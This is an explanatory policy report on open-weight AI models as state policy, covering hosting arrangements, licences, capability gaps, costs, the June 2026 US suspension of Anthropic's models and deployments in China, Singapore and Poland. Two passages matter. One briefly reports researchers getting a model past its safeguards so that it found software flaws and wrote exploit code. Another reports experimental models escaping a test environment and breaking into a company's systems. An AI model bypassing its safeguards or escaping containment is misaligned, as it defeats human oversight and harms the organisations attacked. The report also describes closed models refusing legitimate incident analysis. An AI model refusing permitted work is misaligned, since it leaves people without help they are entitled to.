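# Open-weight AI models as state policy: public-sector use, export to the Global South and governance

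## What is an open-weight model, and how can a state make it policy?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. Chinese companies publish many of the best-known open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The American company Meta publishes Muse Spark Open. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or the developer's chosen hosts, and users can only send requests to the model. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed.

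Governments now set policy on open-weight models. Some pay for them, some run them in their own agencies, and some restrict them. China and the United States both want other countries to build on theirs.

### Running and changing a model

When someone types a question, software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers and combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Answering a question doesn't change the weights, so the model learns nothing from it, though a company that keeps the question can train on it later.

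The calculation is simple but very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one step (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Using a fraction of the weights at a time reduces the arithmetic but saves much less memory, because the next token may use a different fraction and the machine has to keep all the weights within reach. The previous version, Kimi K3, is the same size, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Smaller models need less memory. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and, according to Meta, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

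Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to adapt it to a language or a task. An engineer supplies examples with the desired answers, and a program measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this many times produces a new set of weights, and the modified model is a derivative of the original. The developer of a closed model can offer fine-tuning as a service on its own terms, but someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without relying on such a service.

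### One request, three arrangements

Suppose a clerk in a finance ministry receives a four-page letter from a citizen disputing a tax bill. The clerk pastes it into an AI assistant and asks for a summary and a draft reply.

In the first arrangement the ministry uses a closed model through an API, an interface through which software sends requests to a model running on someone else's servers. The letter is encrypted in transit, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model for it, therefore has the citizen's name and tax affairs in readable form, and only a contract limits what it keeps. The developer can also retire a version of the model or change its behaviour, and it sets how far a customer may customise it, as Munga (2026) explains in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. If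 the developer closes the ministry's account, the clerk has no model to use, because nobody else may run that one.

The second arrangement looks the same to the clerk. The program still sends the letter through an API, but the server belongs to a commercial host that has downloaded an open-weight model and rents out access to it. The host can read the letter, but the model's developer cannot unless it is also the host. This exception is easy to overlook. An official who uses Kimi through Moonshot's own app or API shares data with Moonshot, as in the first arrangement, even though the weights are public. The host picks the version and may update it, but the ministry can also fine-tune a copy and pay a host to run it. If a host cuts the ministry off, the ministry can take the same model to another host. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already selling it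 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out. At that price, a request with a 1,500-token letter and a 500-token reply costs a little over one US cent.

In the third arrangement, the ministry downloads the weights to its own servers. Moonshot AI publishes the commands for doing this with Kimi K3. One installs a free program for running models, and another starts it with the model's name. The model then accepts requests at an address on the ministry's machine, in the format OpenAI uses for its API, so the clerk's program may need little more than a new address. The letter stays within the ministry, provided its network is secure. Only the ministry can change the model, and neither Moonshot nor any host can switch it off.

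That control comes with more work for the ministry. It has to arrange for the system to be patched and ageing versions replaced, and it has to buy and staff the compute, meaning the chips, servers and power. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% the complexity of deployment. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The download may also include program code. One of the loading recipes on Moonshot AI's page switches on a setting that lets code shipped with the weights run on the user's machine, so an agency that follows it is trusting Moonshot's software as well as its model.

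### Open weights without open data

People often call all of these models "open source", but an open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gives OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM as examples, and classes Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta's models as open-weight. He treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia, for instance, releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

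Open-weight models are normally released without their training data, though commentary sometimes misses this. Munga, for example, writes that users can run an open-weight model on their own infrastructure "with its full training data". Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, the usual standard, and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Meta's disclosures for Llama 4, its 2025 model family, are typical. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company describes its sources as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including Instagram posts. The OSAI Index, which grades models on openness, found no datasheet (a document describing the training data) for Llama 4.

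A ministry that has only a model's weights can run the model, test its answers and fine-tune it, but it cannot check which texts the model learned from or whether they included citizens' personal data. It also cannot rebuild the model from scratch, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, that requires the training code and data. A state that wants to audit a model's origins therefore needs an open-source model, and there are far fewer strong open-source models than open-weight ones.

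### What a licence can require

A developer that publishes a model's weights can keep some legal claims to them. Moonshot's terms have tightened with each generation. With Kimi K2, in July 2025, it asked only that very large commercial products display the model's name. The Moonshot AI licence for Kimi K3 keeps that requirement for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It also requires companies whose business is giving others access to language models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3, if they and their affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

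Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions, so neither applies to the finance ministry running K3 on its own servers. The conditions can apply to state enterprises, which are companies a government owns or controls. For example, a national telecom operator that sells other firms access to K3 is a hosting business, and it would probably need Moonshot's agreement before its first sale because the threshold counts the whole group's revenue. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a government computing centre that runs the model for several ministries. Use is not exempt if it makes the model available to "third parties", and the licence does not define whether one ministry is a third party to another.

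Meta aimed its best-known licence condition at a few very large companies. The Llama 2 licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask Meta for a licence, which Fortune (2023) read as a way to lock out rivals. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* set the same threshold. Hardly any public body comes near it, so a second condition matters more to governments. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withheld the rights to the family's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. A developer can thus exclude a whole jurisdiction from a model that the rest of the world may download. Muse Spark Open, released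 in October 2026, has a new licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms".

Open-weight licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military uses that its licence forbade. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer has a legal claim but no technical way to enforce it. Licences therefore constrain large companies with lawyers and something to lose, especially commercial hosts, much more than they constrain a foreign army. They also apply version by version, so a state that builds on one release cannot be sure of the terms of the next.

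### How far behind the open models are

A government that chooses an open-weight model usually gives up some capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. As of 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

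These figures grow by one each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier flagships, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, so the two measures roughly agree.

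The real gap may be larger. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind where the questions are secret. A plausible explanation is that developers of open models tune harder for the public tests. The gap also varies by task. In September 2026 Mozilla judged open models level with closed ones or ahead in building web pages, but clearly behind in expert professional work. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. That difference might matter to an auditor with ten thousand pages of accounts, but probably not to a clerk with a four-page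 letter.

### The instruments of policy

A state can act on open-weight models in four main ways, and most governments that have a policy combine several of them.

A state can fund open-weight models. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A state that pays for the training can also insist on getting the data, which it can seldom get from a company. Support can also be less direct. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that government backing was a substantial but not the only cause of the rise of China's open-weight models, and that this backing is not guaranteed to last.

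A state can buy open-weight models for its own agencies or require agencies to use them. The wording of the tender matters, because a ministry that asks for "an open model" may end up sending its letters to a commercial host. To avoid this, the tender can specify a model that runs on the ministry's own servers, with the right to fine-tune it and keep the result. Procurement rules can also exclude models from particular countries or companies.

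A state can allow or restrict the release of weights, or attach conditions to it. Rules imposed after release have limited effect, because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards and documentation before release, since they can hardly monitor use afterwards. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

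Finally, a state can promote its country's models abroad. As Munga notes, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full American AI stack, meaning the layers of power, chips, cloud, model, data and applications that an AI service depends on. A state can export an open-weight model without the other layers. A foreign ministry can run Muse Spark Open in a rented Asian data centre, or Kimi K3.1 Pro on Huawei's chips, which according to TechNode already support it. This makes weights easy to export, but it gives the exporting state less control over what the buyer does next than a closed model on American servers would.

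## Why might a public agency or state enterprise want a model it can run itself?

A public agency can usually get a more capable model, with far less work, by renting a closed one through an API. It might still run an open-weight model on its own servers to keep its data private, protect itself against a supplier withdrawing service, test and adapt the model, change contractors freely and perhaps save money. Service was suddenly withdrawn in June 2026, when a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. Most agencies are unlikely to save money by running a model themselves.

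### Keeping data in-house

A tax office, a public hospital and a national oil company hold files they cannot show to outsiders. Only a contract keeps those files private on someone else's server, so an agency may prefer to run a model on its own server and depend on its own security.

The difference matters most for secret material. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 think-tank study of the US Department of Defense, describes confidentiality as one of the main barriers to the department's use of generative AI. With a closed model, security officials may have to certify both the contractor that builds an application and the developer of the model inside it. If the department runs an open-weight model on its own machines, they may not need to certify the developer, though they still have to ask whether the weights contain hidden, unwanted behaviour. Contractors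 can then adapt the model on site using classified information.

Developers of closed models also change what customer data they keep. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy carried "real costs" with customers. An agency whose rules forbid a foreign company from keeping its files for a month could not have used Fable 5.

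Moving data in-house can make it less safe, because a ministry with two system administrators may be easier to break into than a large cloud company. Closed models can also serve customers with classified data. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But the Pentagon is a very large customer in the supplier's own country, and a health ministry in a small state can't expect the same terms. If the ministry's e-mail already sits on an American company's servers, it also gains little privacy by moving only its AI.

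### Would a domestic closed model be enough?

In a June 2026 journal article, the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that when a state uses a foreign closed model, its data leaves the country, it cannot oversee the system, and the owner can stop the service at any time. A domestic closed model solves the data and oversight problems, but the company still holds the weights and can switch the service off. Cheung and Wang (2026) describe the article in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. They conclude that, for Beijing, only possession of the weights lets government, banks and the military run a model entirely offline and fine-tune it on classified data.

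A domestic supplier is less risky than a foreign one, though the comparison makes them look equally risky. A government can regulate a company on its own territory, and its courts can enforce a contract that guarantees service. It has little such power over a company abroad.

Even domestic suppliers sometimes refuse to let a government use their models as it wants. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A state that holds the weights avoids such refusals. This benefits the state, but possibly not the people it governs, some of whom will value a supplier's power to refuse.

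### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend their software against hackers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, which regulates exports, ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

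The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws in the company's own tests. Anthropic publicly disputed the order but obeyed it. Good relations with a supplier therefore don't protect a customer if the supplier's government intervenes.

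The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The essay also questions whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question, since the user never receives the weights. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, partly on these grounds, but customers had no access while the order's legality was in dispute.

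On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, about 19 days after switching it off. Foreign users waited longer for Mythos 5; in July The Standard's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* reported that only some "trusted" American organisations could use it.

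The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable future models and trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Customers got back a somewhat different product, because the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

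The suspension probably did little practical damage to a foreign ministry of health or finance. Fable had been on sale for three days, so hardly any agency can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted at the time. Other closed suppliers also remained available. During the suspension, OpenAI expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

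An agency that avoids this risk by running an open-weight model has to work every day with a less capable model, which lags by about three months on Raschka's measure. The interruptions it avoids are occasional, and the only one on record lasted less than three weeks. An open-weight model is therefore a poor choice if the agency needs the strongest model available and can tolerate a pause. It makes more sense for a grid operator or a central bank that has built a model into work that cannot stop, particularly if it fears a longer or wider order than the one in June. An agency can also use closed models from day to day and keep an open-weight model in reserve, but the reserve works only if the agency has machines ready to run it and has practised switching to it.

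Holding the weights secures only the version an agency already has. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Cheung and Wang also relay a July 2026 Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had called in three Chinese AI developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, to discuss limits on their most advanced models. An agency could be left with a downloaded model that still runs but has no available successor.

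### Washington's influence over who gets access

The June order was unusually abrupt, but it was one of several steps that gave the US government a say over access to closed frontier models. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for the most capable ones. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and work with it to choose those partners. The executive order expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

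OpenAI was the next company affected. In late June the White House asked it to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. About 20 companies got the preview on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a general release by 8 July.

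Sources disagree about how much formal power the government has. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future limited releases. A White House official denied this to CNBC and said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the arrangement is a licensing system in practice, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that companies have twice restricted a frontier model because the government wanted them to, once under a legal order and once at its request.

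The administration and the leading AI companies agreed on a fuller version of the voluntary framework in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would not publish it, and that the public would not learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

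A foreign agency therefore cannot plan around rules it does not know. It can look at past restrictions, which so far have been delays. GPT-5.6 was restricted for about two weeks, much less time than open-weight models lag behind closed ones. But specialised models may stay out of reach for longer, as Mythos did, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. This is a stronger argument for keeping an open-weight model in reserve than for giving up closed models altogether.

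### Testing and adapting the model

Before a finance ministry lets a model draft replies to taxpayers, it should find out how often the model gets the law wrong. It could have the model answer 500 old letters and ask experienced clerks to mark the drafts for errors. This test works as well on a closed model as on an open one, but the result holds only for the version tested, and the developer of a closed model may later change that version or its filters, as Anthropic did with Fable. If the ministry holds the weights, the model it tested in March is still the one it runs in September, unless its own staff have changed it.

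Access to the weights also helps engineers find out why a model fails. CSIS notes that the performance of closed models has shifted over time, and that contractors with the weights could diagnose such problems better. They could also retrain the model on government data when circumstances change, for instance after a tax reform. If the agency used a closed developer's fine-tuning service, it would have to send that data to the developer.

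A developer's safeguards can also block legitimate work. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face staff tried to reconstruct the attack with leading closed models, which refused to analyse the records because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. This account comes from the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a company with an interest in open-weight models. A national cyber-security agency could easily face the same refusals while responding to an attack, when it would be hard to look for another model.

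Governments can test closed models too, if they have enough influence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5, and the British government's AI Security Institute helped to attack them before the launch. Both bodies have expert staff and a working relationship with Anthropic. Most states have neither, and without expert staff the weights don't help much either, because an agency needs the skill to mark a few hundred letters properly before it can learn anything from inspecting 70 billion numbers. For an agency without that skill, the main benefit of holding the weights is that the model stays fixed, though its own staff must then decide when to replace it.

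### Changing contractors without changing models

Public buyers have long experience of overpaying the only company that can maintain what they bought. CSIS gives the example of the US Army's programme for a new long-range assault aircraft, worth nearly $70 billion. The Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder's plans did not fully meet its requirements for an open, modular design. The winning company offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS argues that model weights are the AI equivalent of that data. Any competent firm can compete to retrain and maintain a system built on an open-weight model, but if a contractor uses a closed model, other firms bidding to take over the work cannot retrain it.

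The market for closed models is also concentrated. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' production use of language-model APIs. A flaw or price rise at one of them, or a government decision about it, could affect many customers at once.

Three rival suppliers may be enough for a buyer that keeps its software flexible. Many models accept requests in the same format, so a ministry could contract with two closed developers and switch between them in an afternoon. That would protect it from one company's prices and failures, but if both companies are American, it would still be exposed to US government decisions.

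An agency that uses an open-weight model can still become dependent on a contractor. A firm that fine-tunes a model for a ministry may claim to own the result, which would tie the ministry to that firm almost as closely as to a closed developer. To prevent this, the contract has to give the ministry the fine-tuned model, the training examples and the instructions for repeating the process. Even then, the ministry would have to repeat the fine-tuning if it changed models, because adjustments to one model's weights can't be applied to a model with a different design. CSIS also suggests that open-weight models should help buyers who never run one, because a credible alternative gives them more leverage with closed suppliers.

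### What it costs to run a model

The cost of hosting a model depends first on how much memory it needs. That is the number of parameters (another name for the weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes. Engineers can round the parameters to 4 bits (half a byte) each, which reduces this to 35 gigabytes but usually makes the model less accurate. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the 16-bit version needs two chips and the 4-bit version needs one.

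The largest open-weight models are far bigger. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits each, so Moonshot has already compressed them. The weights alone would fill twenty such chips.

The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing. If the 70-billion-parameter model uses a third of a megabyte per token, a 2,000-token request, like the clerk's letter and reply, needs about 0.7 gigabytes, and 50 clerks making such requests at once need more than 30 gigabytes. A server with enough memory to run the compressed model for one user may run out when many people use it at the same time.

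Whether hosting saves money depends on volume. An API customer pays for each token, while an agency with its own server pays roughly the same amount each month regardless of use. The break-even volume is the fixed monthly cost divided by the API price. If the server costs $20,000 a month and the API charges $4 per million tokens, the two cost the same at 5 billion tokens a month, or 2.5 million of the clerk's letters.

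These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary widely. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens at its June preview. At those prices, the clerk's letter would have cost just over two cents, and a $20,000 server would have broken even at about 890,000 letters. But a 70-billion-parameter model cannot replace GPT-5.6 Sol on hard tasks. A fairer comparison is with a commercial host that rents out the same open-weight model, which may charge much less than $4.

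The $20,000 also leaves out staff costs. If the agency needs two engineers at $8,000 a month each and spends $4,000 a month on security checks, the fixed cost and the break-even volume both double.

| Illustrative case | Fixed cost per month | API price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server only | $20,000 | $4 | 5 billion tokens |
| Server, staff and security | $40,000 | $4 | 10 billion tokens |
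| The same, with a cheaper API | $40,000 | $1 | 40 billion tokens |

An agency may never reach these volumes, because its server is idle for most of the week. Suppose the server can process 8 billion tokens a month running day and night. An office that is open eight hours a day, 21 days a month, uses it for 168 of the month's 720 hours. Even if clerks keep it fully busy during those hours, it processes fewer than 1.9 billion tokens. At that volume, the server alone costs almost $11 per million tokens, or more than $21 with staff and security included, compared with $4 for the API. A commercial host avoids much of this waste by running other customers' work during the quiet hours.

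An agency can also run large jobs at night, such as indexing an archive, or several ministries can share one server. A state bank with call centres and thousands of programmers might reach the break-even volume by itself. If 1,000 employees each use 250,000 tokens a day, 20 days a month, they use 5 billion tokens a month. CSIS thought that open models could reduce the Pentagon's maintenance costs, but it had no figures and recommended that the department collect some.

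A ministry that handles 100,000 letters a month would pay about $800 a month for an API at $4 per million tokens. Running its own server, with staff and security, would cost $40,000 a month. The extra $39,200 would pay for privacy, continuity and control over which version of the model it uses. An intelligence service might consider that a good price, but a parks department would find it hard to justify.

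## What have governments done with open-weight models in their own institutions?

Governments can adopt an existing open-weight model unchanged for their own institutions, adapt one to their languages, or train one from scratch. Chinese cities and state enterprises adopted DeepSeek's models in large numbers in 2025. Singapore and Poland adapted foreign models, while Switzerland and South Korea trained their own. Most of the public evidence on these programmes consists of announcements and test scores, though Poland has also published figures on how people rate the answers they get.

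### Adopting DeepSeek in China

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Chinese local governments began installing it within weeks. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. The count does not include how many officials used the model or for how much of their work. The central government had not yet said whether it would adopt DeepSeek itself.

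Much of the early work involved answering enquiries. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, used DeepSeek in a chatbot about city services, its complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system. Beijing's city government launched an assistant on 4 March to help businesses register and fill in forms. Shenzhen trained its staff to use the model and promised that human staff would remain available around the clock. In Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, officials put R1 on the government's own network and opened it to every department, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work*. The state-run newspaper also repeats the district's claim of "significant results" from 34 AI applications, but Longgang had been launching those applications since 2024, so R1 cannot account for all the results.

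Other cities were still deciding what they wanted. In March 2025 the Xiamen City Data Administration (2025) published a list of 58 AI uses that 16 of the city's offices hoped to buy, with a contact official for each. One office wanted a constantly updated database for rating creditworthiness. The list is good evidence of demand, but Xiamen had not yet built the systems on it.

State enterprises moved just as fast, with the central government's encouragement. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the companies that China's central government owns, held a meeting on AI on 19 February 2025. There it told the companies to seize the strategic opportunities that AI offered, according to Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation*. In August SASAC published a first batch of 40 "strategic and high-value" uses of AI in these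 companies, as Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025) reported. Ren (2026), in *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*, reports that by February 2026 SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, was also asking the companies to become key providers of computing infrastructure and to spread AI to other sectors.

In these accounts, SASAC asks for AI in general and does not insist on DeepSeek or open weights. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued that October with the state planning agency, also do not recommend particular models or providers to government offices. The many organisations that rushed to adopt DeepSeek therefore seem to have been responding to general pressure more than to a specific order, and to have chosen the most famous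 Chinese model they could install themselves.

Li (2025) reports in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* that at least six large energy and chemical companies, including Sinopec, PetroChina and China Southern Power Grid, had finished private installations of DeepSeek by late February 2025. They connected it to language models they already had, so these cases fall between adopting a model and adapting one. R1 had been out for only five weeks by then, so the companies could hardly have measured its effect.

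A manager at a unit of PipeChina, the state pipeline company, told Chinese state television that its control centres could draw up production plans in minutes instead of four hours. He also said that simulating the construction of a salt cavern for gas storage would take one hour instead of tens of days. Asia Times, which relayed the interview, quotes him crediting "DeepSeek and other large language models", so DeepSeek's share is unclear. The larger saving is also hard to attribute to a language model alone, because simulating a salt cavern requires specialised physics software.

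The best evidence of waste comes from the suppliers of the equipment. Many state buyers got DeepSeek by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server delivered with the model already installed. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translates an investigation of this market by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Leiphone's reporter asked many suppliers about repeat orders and found only one that had any, from a research institute that bought two more machines. Enquiries fell from hundreds a day in early March 2025 to little more than ten a day from April.

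Leiphone's sources blamed rushed purchases by state enterprises and local governments, which had wanted to announce that they used DeepSeek and gave little thought to the software around the model or to whether a smaller version would be better value. In large hospitals the machines could not always handle enough users at once, and small hospitals often had record systems too old to connect. Suppliers also announced that products worked together before they had made them compatible, which is a reason to doubt some of the launch reports.

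This testimony comes from disappointed salespeople a few months into a boom. A buyer with one server may not need a second so soon. Some installations also worked, mainly where the supplier had added the customer's own data and a more specialised model. Still, the testimony shows that a count of installations, such as Zhiding's 72, is a poor measure of use.

### Adapting a foreign model in Singapore and Poland

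Adapting a model usually means training it further on text in the target languages, then fine-tuning it. The state pays only for these two stages, because a foreign company has already paid for the initial training, which is the most expensive stage.

AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, began work in 2023 on SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. The minister of state Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION shares a budget of S$70 million with a second national model, MERaLiON. He described SEA-LION as a base for others to build on and said that it did not compete with frontier models.

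AI Singapore has changed its base model more than once. *SEA-LION*, the paper on the third version of its models, describes one model built on Meta's Llama and another on Google's Gemma. In November 2025 the programme moved to Alibaba's Qwen, as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported. The new base, Qwen3-32B, already covered 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba gave technical support and trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3% of the 36 trillion it had used to train the base. AI Singapore contributed regional data and tested the model.

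SEA-LION version 4.5, from May 2026, relies on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to AI Singapore's model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the engineers started from Qwen3.6-27B and improved it by distillation, training it to match the probabilities that a larger Qwen model gives each possible next token. The result runs on a single H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, at about 49 tokens a second for one user, so a 500-token reply to a citizen's letter would take about ten seconds.

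Anyone may use this version commercially under the MIT licence, but according to the model card, AI Singapore has not trained it for safety or tested whether hostile users can manipulate it. A ministry would have to do both before letting the public talk to it. The card lists seven Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese and Vietnamese, but not Khmer or Lao, which the third version covered.

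The main published result is a ranking in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*, which put the November 2025 model first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of Southeast Asian language tests that AI Singapore helped create. As evidence of take-up, Tan cited a developer contest in which more than 200 teams from around the region registered. The registrations show interest in building with models like SEA-LION, but not how much any Singaporean agency uses one.

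The evidence is better for Poland, a democracy whose government runs an open-weight model in a service for the public. A group of Polish research institutes began work on PLLuM, the Polish Large Language Model, in 2023. In February 2025 the government launched the first models, which were adapted from Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral. By then it had allocated 14.5 million zloty (€3.5 million) to development and planned to spend another 19 million on introducing PLLuM into public administration, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland launches Polish large language model* (2025). The two sums total about €8 million.

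On 31 December 2025 the digital ministry added an assistant based on PLLuM to mObywatel, the state's app for digital identity documents and public services, as deputy minister Standerski (2026) told parliament. A user can ask how to register a birth, for instance, and get an answer with a link to the service if the app offers it. The assistant draws only on official documents and is designed not to give opinions. The ministry runs the model on infrastructure it manages, strips personal details from each message and does not link conversations to users. The state controls both the model and the data, which makes this a full version of the third arrangement in the finance ministry example.

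OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) reports that the assistant was used 600,000 times in its first two months, or roughly 10,000 times a day. The app has more than 12 million users, according to the Polish government's *Expanding Digital Public Services Through "mObywatel"*, so that is about one use for every twenty users. Users who rated single answers gave a positive vote to 62% of them. Of the users who rated whole conversations, 44% called them good or very good and 44% called them bad or very bad.

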